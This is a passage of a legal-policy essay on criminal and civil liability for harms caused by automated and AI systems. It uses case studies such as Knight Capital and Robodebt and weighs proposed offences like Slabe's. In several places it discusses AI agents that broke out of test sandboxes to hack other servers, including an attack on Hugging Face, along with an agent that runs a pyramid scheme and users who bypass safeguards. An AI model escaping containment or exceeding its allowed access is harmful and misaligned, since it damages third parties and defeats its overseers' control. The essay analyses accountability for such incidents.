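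Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not need to prove that anybody knew of the error, because its rule required firms with direct market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks, including those of automated systems. Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to its order system, so it could not stop the orders when losses passed a limit.

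The SEC (2013) announced in October 2013 that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under that rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC took no action against the technician.

The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. Investors rescued Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with its rival Getco, Finextra reports. Knight bore most of the harm itself, since other traders profited from its mistakes and the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. That makes the case poor evidence that small fines are enough for AI developers, because when an agent breaks into someone else's server, most of the harm can fall on the victim.

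### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system spread annual income from tax records evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system divided her annual income of A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year, and so treated her as having earned an undeclared A$1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits. Unless she could explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier, the government would demand money back.

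The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some went without food and some took their own lives.

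The victims received money in three stages. In 2020 the government agreed to a package that SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* describes as a payout of more than A$1.8 billion. Much of it must have been cancelled debts, since the government had collected far less. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, with up to A$475 million more in compensation.

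The second settlement was much larger partly because of new evidence about what officials had known. The judge who approved the first settlement thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, then released thousands of documents, including evidence that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014. The victims could now claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known about, or been recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the risk of harm.

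Justice Beach, who approved the second settlement, said this claim is not easy to prove against individual officials. But he thought that if they were liable, holding the government liable too would have been "smooth sailing", because they had acted in the course of their work.

Under the new Robodebt settlement, people from whom the government took money can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who did not pay, or owed at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they prove a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Relatives who became mentally ill after a Robodebt-related death can also claim. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

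### What happened to the officials

Nobody has faced criminal charges for running Robodebt. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Scott Morrison, who had been the responsible minister and later became prime minister. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the NACC made no finding of corruption against Morrison. The NACC did find that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one in 2015 by misleading another department and the other in 2017 by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

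The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Important admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry that compels people to answer questions can therefore establish what happened without producing enough usable evidence for a prosecution. A separate inquiry found that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total, but only four of them received sanctions.

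Ministers and officials commonly said they had not known or understood what the system did. *Rethinking Public Responsibility* argues that this matters less if we judge the government by its system, as Bant's model of systems intentionality judges companies. People on benefits often have unstable incomes, so a system that averaged those incomes was bound to produce false debts. The government also removed the staff checks that used to follow averaging, and it made recipients disprove their debts. When a tribunal rejected a debt, the government did not appeal, and because only appeal decisions were published, other victims did not hear about the ruling.

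Bant concludes that the scheme showed serious recklessness and arguably a "predatory" purpose of raising revenue from people who could not defend themselves. The case for recklessness is strong, at least from 2017, when the scheme's problems were becoming well known. Her claim about predatory purpose is more debatable, because the government also expected to find genuine overpayments, and officials could have been indifferent to false debts without wanting them.

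Bant calls her analysis a thought experiment, and the Robodebt class action relied on what individual officials knew. Robodebt also fits her model better than an AI agent does, because its designers built the faulty calculation into it from the start.

### Did the nearest human take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits the two prosecutions of drivers. Vasquez and Riad have criminal records, and Uber and Tesla do not. Blaming the drivers is not obviously unfair, since both were supposed to watch the road, but the criminal cases did not address the companies' own choices, such as Uber's decision to rely on one easily distracted person.

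Prosecutors had practical reasons for charging the drivers. Traffic and homicide laws already cover a careless driver, and a camera in Uber's car had recorded Vasquez looking down. It is much harder to work out who was responsible for a design that several teams developed over months.

The other cases fit this pattern less closely. In Florida the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay large damages. Cruise's taxi had nobody at the wheel, so attention turned to the company and to the employees who had dealt with regulators, and some of those employees lost their jobs. The SEC pursued Knight but not its technician. Under Robodebt, the people closest to the system were its victims, and the government at first treated them as if they had misreported their income.

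An AI agent has no driver either, and in the Hugging Face attack the closest equivalent would be the on-call staff who let the test continue in June. Knight's treatment seems the better precedent for them, because one person's missed warning should be able to cause so much damage only if the organisation's other safeguards are weak.

### What five cases cannot tell us

These cases cannot show how often companies face charges when their automated systems do harm. They are famous partly because somebody died, a company nearly collapsed or a government admitted breaking the law. A list like this leaves out harm that nobody noticed or complained about, and claims that ended in confidential settlements. The cases also come from only two countries and from industries with very different rules.

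Even five cases picked at random would be too few to show much about how often prosecutors charge the organisation. The chance that exactly one of the five led to such a charge would be about 20% if prosecutors charged the organisation in 5% of all such cases, and about 16% if they did so in 50%.

| | Uber, 2018 | Tesla, 2019 | Cruise, 2023 | Knight, 2012 | Robodebt, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
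| What the system did | Hit and killed a pedestrian | Ran through junctions in two crashes, killing three people | Ran over a pedestrian, then dragged her | Sent over 4 million unwanted orders | Claimed A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts |
| Who faced criminal charges | The safety driver: three years' probation | The driver in California: two years' probation | The company, for a false report | Nobody | Nobody |
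| What regulators and other authorities imposed | No known fine | A recall and pressure to change its marketing | $2.1 million in fines and penalties over its reporting; suspended permits | $12 million and an outside consultant | Sanctions against four officials |
| What victims received | A confidential settlement | $23,000 restitution in California; $243 million awarded in Florida, under appeal | A reported $8–12 million | No compensation fund; Knight bore most of the loss | Refunds and cancelled debts, A$112 million, then up to A$475 million |
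| What changed | Arizona testing ended; business later sold | More driver warnings; "Autopilot" dropped from Californian marketing | Software recall; robotaxi business closed | Controls reviewed; firm rescued and merged | Scheme ended; budget and oversight procedures changed |
| How long it took | Over 5 years to the driver's sentence | 3½ years to the Californian sentence; over 6 to the Florida verdict | 13 months to the criminal settlement | 14 months to the penalty | 11 years from launch to the second settlement |

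## Should failing to prevent AI harm be a crime?

After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a woman along a street, prosecutors charged the company over its report to regulators, not over the dragging itself. In the United States and Britain, a company that carelessly lets an AI agent break into a stranger's computers probably commits no crime. Some lawyers would close this gap with an offence that requires no guilty mind. Such an offence would probably deter little more than a well-designed civil penalty could, so the case for it rests mainly on public condemnation, which a company deserves only if it was seriously careless.

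### What a conviction adds

A thief and a rival shop can each cost a shopkeeper $1,000, but only the thief treats the shopkeeper's rights as if they did not matter. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Friedman, 2000) argues that a conviction publicly rejects that attitude and that even punitive damages cannot, because people understand a civil judgment as putting a price on harm. A company that faced only civil claims could treat them as a cost of doing business and avoid condemnation by paying.

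Friedman argues that it makes sense to condemn a company, even though it cannot feel shame, because people already think of companies as having characters of their own. In 1999, for example, a campaigner against a takeover of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's called the company "a living, breathing organism". Companies also take part in public debates about what the law should be, so he thinks it would be unfair to exempt them from the condemnation that other participants risk. This second argument applies well to AI developers, which lobby heavily over AI laws.

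After a conviction, a judge can also supervise a company's reform. A jury convicted Pacific Gas and Electric in the pipeline case in 2016, and the company spent the next five years on probation. During that time its equipment started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people. The supervising judge wrote in 2022 that the company would leave probation as "a continuing menace to California". A judge supervising an AI developer would also have to deal with technology that could change completely within five years.

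Some convictions also prevent a company from doing business. When a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm had to stop auditing listed companies, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

### Khanna's case for civil liability

Vikramaditya Khanna, a law professor at the University of Michigan, asked in a 1996 article what purpose corporate criminal liability serves, and answered "almost none". *What Rises from the Ashes?* (Khanna, 2022) restates the argument, which is that nobody can imprison a company and a legislature can attach every other sanction to a civil judgment. For example, when TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its failure to guard against money laundering, a banking regulator, not the criminal court, limited the growth of its American business.

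Khanna doubts that a criminal case damages a company's reputation much more than a civil one. Studies of share prices find no great difference between the two, and investors seem to react to what the company did. He notes that people remember the $125 million criminal settlement over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill less well than the $5 billion in punitive damages, which courts later reduced. He compares the stigma of a conviction to an "unguided missile", because nobody can control how much harm it does or to whom. Many Arthur Andersen employees, for example, lost their jobs after the firm was prosecuted.

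The history also supports him. English courts began convicting towns in the seventeenth century for failing to repair roads and bridges. Public nuisance was then a crime, and the town was often the only party that could be held responsible. Criminal law was needed because no public agency could bring a civil case. California's attorney general can now bring a civil claim for public nuisance against OpenAI, and civil investigators can demand documents and testimony much as a grand jury can.

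Criminal trials also cost more than civil cases and are harder to win. Suppose an agency has $20 million to spend on cases that each carry a $50 million penalty. If a prosecution costs $4 million and succeeds half the time, the agency can expect 2.5 convictions and $125 million in penalties. If a civil case costs $2 million and succeeds 80% of the time, it can expect eight judgments and $400 million. These figures are invented, but a real agency would face the same kind of choice.

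Khanna is mostly right about an AI developer's incentives. OpenAI's customers were not the victims of the Hugging Face attack, so a conviction would give them little new reason to leave. The company's researchers might care more, since they can easily find work at a rival. But there is little evidence that employees react this way, and Khanna asks why anyone would want innocent staff to bear the stigma.

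His argument is weaker as a description of present law, because many of the civil sanctions he relies on do not exist, though they could. The FTC, for example, usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Supporters of a new crime could point to such gaps, but lawmakers could also fill them with a better civil statute.

Civil liability has a harder time replacing the condemnation that comes with a criminal conviction. Khanna treats blame and sending a message as possible exceptions to his argument, though he asks who the message is for and whether convicting an executive would reach them better. A civil court can find that OpenAI was negligent and order it to pay, but few people would take that to mean the company had committed a serious wrong. Whether the company had committed a serious wrong depends on what the offence requires.

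### Crimes that do not require a guilty company

Lawmakers have already created several crimes that do not depend on what a company, or the executive in charge, intended.

| Model | Who can be guilty | What replaces that defendant's intent |
|---|---|---|
| UK failure-to-prevent offences | The company | Another person's crime, together with the company's failure to prove that its precautions were good enough |
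| UK corporate manslaughter | The organisation | A gross breach of a duty of care that causes a death |
| Strict-liability regulatory offences | A company or an individual | Nothing beyond the forbidden act or result, though some statutes allow a defence of due care |
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | An individual executive | The power to prevent or correct a violation, and a failure to use it |

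In the UK, it has been an offence to fail to prevent bribery since 2011, the facilitation of tax evasion since 2017 and fraud since September 2025. Suppose a salesman at a large software firm commits fraud by lying to a customer to win a contract, intending the firm to benefit. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the firm is guilty too, even if no manager knew. It has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

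The offence of failing to prevent fraud applies only to large organisations, which must meet two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and a balance sheet above £18 million (Comsure, *Joint SFO-CPS Corporate Prosecution Guidance on “FAILURE TO PREVENT FRAUD” OFFENCE*, 2025). Clifford Chance (2026) expects that prosecutors will often prefer the new rule on senior managers' crimes, because it covers more offences and does not require an intention to benefit the company.

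If the salesman were an AI agent, section 199 would not apply, because an AI agent is not a person and so cannot commit fraud. Hacking is not on the list of frauds in any case. The existing offences can be proved without showing that the company had a guilty mind, but they still require that someone else had one.

Corporate manslaughter does not require even that. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The prosecution of its owner collapsed because no one senior enough to be treated in law as the company was personally guilty of manslaughter. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury can instead convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and if senior management was responsible for a substantial part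 of that failure. The Act could apply if a hospital's badly supervised AI agent fatally altered a prescription, but not if the agent only wrecked a server.

A person or company can be convicted of a strict-liability offence without proof of a guilty mind or carelessness. In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), leaves and brambles blocked the pumps at a paper factory, and dirty water overflowed into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution without proof that it knew of the overflow or had been negligent. The fine was £20. Parliament has since allowed much larger fines, but English judges still consider a polluter's state of mind when setting the amount.

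American courts have extended similar reasoning to executives. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a firm that repackaged medicines had shipped some that were mislabelled or too weak. The jury could not agree about the firm but convicted its president, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction although he had not shipped anything himself. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had warned the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees about rodents in a warehouse. He left the problem to subordinates, who did not solve it, and a court convicted him and fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld that conviction too, but accepted that executives have a defence if they were powerless to prevent the violation.

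The punishments are sometimes heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had caused a large salmonella outbreak. But the doctrine comes from food and drug law, so prosecutors could not use it against OpenAI's executives unless Congress passed a similar statute for AI.

### An offence built for AI systems

Slabe proposes adapting the British fraud offence. A case would proceed in three steps:

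1. The prosecution proves that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. It does not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The prosecution proves that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company counts as deployment, and so does releasing it to the public.
3. The company is guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

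The main change from section 199 is that the offence would require harm instead of an underlying crime, so prosecutors would not have to fit an agent's behaviour into a hacking statute written for people. Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's idea of treating the agent as an employee, partly because a company's safeguards would have no bearing on its guilt under Diamantis's idea, and partly because a pattern of harm can be expensive to prove.

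Slabe does not say how much harm should be enough or which kinds should count. His second step also produces some odd results. A hospital that rented an agent and gave it far too much access would escape liability because it did not develop the agent, while the developer would have to defend itself. A developer that published a model for anyone to download might have to justify its precautions years later, after a stranger had removed them.

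### The Hugging Face case under Slabe's offence

Prosecutors could not charge OpenAI with a new offence for the events of July 2026, because neither American nor British law allows retroactive convictions of this kind. But the facts are a good test of how the offence would work.

The threshold might be the biggest obstacle, since there would be no case if the law required death or injury. If it required $1 million of loss, the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding the servers might well exceed that. The second step would be easy because OpenAI built the model and ran the test itself.

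The trial would then be about precautions. OpenAI could point to its sandbox, network alerts and on-call staff, and say that no company had experienced an attack like this before. The prosecution would answer with the same evidence a negligence claimant would use: the warnings in May, the restart in July and the unused monitoring software. A jury would probably reject OpenAI's defence, mainly because of the software.

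Anthropic would have a somewhat better defence for Claude's break-ins, because it could argue it had relied on an outside firm to seal the test environment. The prosecution could ask why nobody at Anthropic had checked. The harm was also smaller, so the case might not meet the threshold.

Slabe's offence could also apply to deliberate misuse. After an espionage campaign like the Chinese one that used Claude, Anthropic would have to prove that its precautions against misuse were reasonable, even though the spies were the main wrongdoers. Lawmakers who wanted to address only unintended harm would need to exclude such cases.

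### Italy's offence of omitted safety measures

Italy has gone further than the United States or the UK. *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025), its national AI law, requires the government to write new crimes. While the law was still a bill, the Senato della Repubblica, Italy's upper house, said these crimes would cover failures to adopt or update security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. Under the final law, the failure must put life, safety or national security in concrete danger, and the offender must have acted intentionally or negligently.

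The Italian cabinet approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026, and Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the version that parliament received two weeks later. The draft would add Article 437-bis to the criminal code, covering people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use high-risk AI systems and fail to take suitable measures against malfunctions or tampering. Piva, in *AI*, writes that an offender must have acted wilfully or with gross negligence, and that organisations would also be liable under Decree 231, Italy's existing law on corporate crime. The government gave its final approval on 4 August, but the official gazette had not published the text in September, so details of the final text may differ.

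Slabe's offence requires harm, but prosecutors can leave it to the defendant to disprove fault. The Italian offence requires fault but lets prosecutors act before anyone is harmed. If a hospital's engineers knowingly left a diagnostic system open to tampering, for example, a prosecutor could act before it hurt a patient. This is an advantage where the harm would be a death. It also means punishing people for accidents that never happened, which is easier to accept because the carelessness must be gross.

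The Italian offence would probably not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A research prototype for hacking tests does not obviously fall into any of the EU's high-risk categories, which cover uses such as hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. The case would also need some connection with Italy for an Italian court to hear it.

### Agents that hire people

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through freelancing websites to register a company and organise meetings. The user never wanted a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the freelancers may each know too little to be guilty. Krook considers the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers in several such scenarios. Of 20 possible outcomes, he finds that somebody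 is clearly guilty in only one, where a user deliberately orders a crime. In ten others, guilt depends on what somebody knew or how careless they were.

Those numbers depend on which scenarios he chose, and five of the 20 outcomes are about the agent, which can never be guilty. But the pyramid scheme exposes a weakness in the British model, because if no human committed fraud, there was no fraud for a company to prevent. Slabe's offence would apply if the victims lost enough money, and the developer would have to show that it had tried to stop its agent from running scams.

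Krook would go further and hold developers strictly liable for offences that create systemic risks, such as an attack on infrastructure. He compares an escaped agent to toxic chemicals leaking into a river. He would also consider applying Bant's approach to companies with poor safety cultures, and making it a crime for users to bypass a model's safeguards. He rejects punishing the agent itself because anyone could start a new copy.

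The comparison with chemicals fits some AI risks better than others. Factory operators know how to keep waste in a tank, whereas Krook concedes that developers have studied attacks on AI systems for over 20 years and still cannot prevent users from defeating safeguards. A strict-liability crime would convict a developer that had taken every known precaution. Slabe also points out that transporting nuclear waste serves one narrow purpose, so society loses little by discouraging some of it, while AI has many valuable uses. He would reserve strict liability for simpler duties, such as reporting an incident on time.

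### Who should have to prove carelessness?

The most controversial part of Slabe's proposal is that the company must prove its innocence. Suppose jurors think there is a 55% chance that a developer was careless. In an ordinary negligence prosecution they would have to acquit, because 55% is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under Slabe's offence they would convict, because the developer has shown only a 45% chance that it was careful.

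Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence, and a developer ought to know which safeguards it was using. British employers accused of breaking health and safety law have long had to prove that they did everything reasonably practicable, and the Court of Appeal upheld this rule in 2002. The US Supreme Court also lets legislatures require defendants to prove some defences, but not to disprove an element of the crime.

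However, those precedents show only that a reversed burden is lawful, and it may still be unwise. Lawmakers could deal with the evidence problem more directly by requiring developers to keep logs and hand them over. They could also require the company to produce some evidence of its precautions, while the prosecution would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that those precautions were inadequate. Convictions would be harder to win than under a reversed burden, but they would be stronger evidence that the company was at fault.

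### How would a company know what is reasonable?

A developer could fairly object that nobody has yet settled which precautions are reasonable when testing agents that hack. British guidance on preventing fraud might not reassure the developer much. *Failure to prevent fraud*, in Solicitors Journal, lists the guidance's six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment from the top, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review. Even following the guidance strictly does not guarantee a defence.

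These principles are general, but they would require specific precautions. Due diligence would include checking the work of an outside firm that builds test environments, and monitoring would include switching on the monitoring software. Krook suggests borrowing a rule from English medical negligence cases, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of experts accepts and that withstands logical scrutiny. Lawmakers could also specify a few minimum precautions for hacking tests and punish only gross departures from good practice elsewhere. A company might still misjudge what a jury would accept, but only if its conduct fell well below the standard.

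Another worry is that companies would produce documents without making their AI agents safer. A developer could hire consultants to write a 200-page policy, make everyone take an online course and show both to the jury. The British guidance addresses this by telling companies to fit their procedures to their own risks. Paper compliance may also be easier to expose in AI cases than in bribery cases. It is hard to tell whether a course on honesty changed how a salesman behaves abroad, but an investigator can check whether a program was running on 9 July, who received its alerts and whether that person could stop the test.

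### Would developers stop testing and reporting?

If a failed test could lead to a conviction, some developers might run fewer tests. The offence would limit this effect by also covering released models, because a company that skipped its hacking tests would struggle to prove it had taken reasonable precautions if its product later hacked somebody. The threat of conviction would still be greater for a test that went wrong than for one that was skipped, because only the failed test would leave detailed records.

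Reporting is a harder problem, because the threat of a conviction would give companies another reason not to look for incidents. Khanna cites work by the law professor Jennifer Arlen on this trade-off. The law can ease it by protecting the information a company uncovers or by reducing the penalty.

British experience with self-reporting is mixed. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, reported bribery by its own staff, but prosecutors still charged it, and a jury convicted it in 2018 of failing to prevent the bribery. The judge imposed no punishment because the firm was dormant and had no assets. Prosecutors have since offered more to companies that come forward. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, said in April 2025 that a company that reported itself and cooperated would normally be able to negotiate a settlement instead of facing trial. Its *SFO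 Cooperation Guidance* (2025) explains how to do both.

Even a successful settlement can take years. Ultra Electronics, a British manufacturer, reported suspected corruption in its overseas contracts in 2018. According to Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026), a court approved its settlement on 1 May 2026, after the company's owners and leaders had changed. Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and to report on its compliance programme for three years. An investigation that long would do little to correct an AI developer's behaviour, since the model involved would be obsolete before it ended. Guaranteeing that companies won't be prosecuted for incidents they report within days, unless they were grossly careless, would be a better incentive.

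### How often prosecutors use the British offences

The failure-to-prevent offences have produced few cases. The table counts companies, and the bribery figures are minimums because there seems to be no single official list.

| Offence | In force since | Convictions | Deferred prosecution agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to prevent bribery | July 2011 | At least 4 | At least 8 |
| Failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion | September 2017 | None known | None known |
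| Failing to prevent fraud | September 2025 | None reported by August 2026 | None reported by August 2026 |

The bribery convictions include those of Petrofac, an oil services company, and a subsidiary of the commodities trader Glencore. Rolls-Royce and Airbus are among the companies that settled. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) describes Ultra's agreement as the first in five years and the twelfth of any kind since such agreements were introduced, apparently counting only those made by the Serious Fraud Office.

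Nobody was charged under the tax evasion offence for almost eight years. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) reports that the tax authority brought the first case in August 2025, against Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm near Manchester, over alleged fraud involving tax credits for research. VinciWorks, which sells compliance training, gives a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027, ten years after the offence came into force.

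It is too early to say much about the fraud offence, which covers only conduct since September 2025. Before it took effect, the Serious Fraud Office's director, Nick Ephgrave, warned unprepared companies that "we're coming after them". Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* suggests that investigations are slow, but also that companies may have improved their controls and so committed fewer offences.

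Slabe makes a similar argument for his proposal, which he says is meant to change how the industry behaves, not to produce convictions. He could be right, but the number of cases alone can't show it, because there would be few prosecutions whether the offence worked perfectly or nobody enforced it. Research on cartels and paper mills suggests that companies respond when they expect to be caught, so an AI offence that prosecutors used once a decade would probably have little effect after companies hired compliance staff in the first year. Corporate manslaughter is not a very encouraging precedent either. British courts have convicted a few dozen organisations of it since 2008, mostly small ones whose directors were closely involved in the work.

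### Would a conviction still condemn?

If a company can commit an offence without a guilty mind, people may stop thinking of that offence as a crime. Few people would think less of a paper factory because brambles had blocked its pumps. *But We Haven't Got Corporate Criminal Law!* (2022) argues that companies already avoid real condemnation. It finds that American law's treatment of companies has none of four features that might distinguish criminal law: uniquely demanding procedure, the worst conduct, the harshest penalties and a distinctive moral message. It calls the practice "a pantomime". Settlements add to the problem, because a company can avoid a conviction by paying a large sum and promising to improve.

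Friedman's defence of corporate convictions also fits Slabe's offence imperfectly. Friedman says that criminal trials are about knowledge and intent, and that the high standard of proof reflects how serious it is to condemn somebody. Slabe's offence would require neither knowledge nor intent, and it would let a jury convict a company that had only probably been careless. Its convictions would be much like the civil judgments that Friedman considers inadequate.

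Slabe's best reply is that his defence protects careful companies, so a conviction would still mean that the defendant had failed to take reasonable care. Corporate manslaughter also shows that people can condemn an organisation for negligence when it is bad enough. But manslaughter requires the breach to be gross and the prosecution to prove it, and Slabe's offence requires neither. He could preserve more of the stigma by adopting both requirements and leaving ordinary carelessness to civil penalties.

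OpenAI would then have a better chance of acquittal. Forgetting to connect a monitoring program to one set of tests sounds like an ordinary mistake, even though the consequences were serious. Restarting the tests would look much worse if the people who approved it knew that agents had already reached the internet but they had not checked how.
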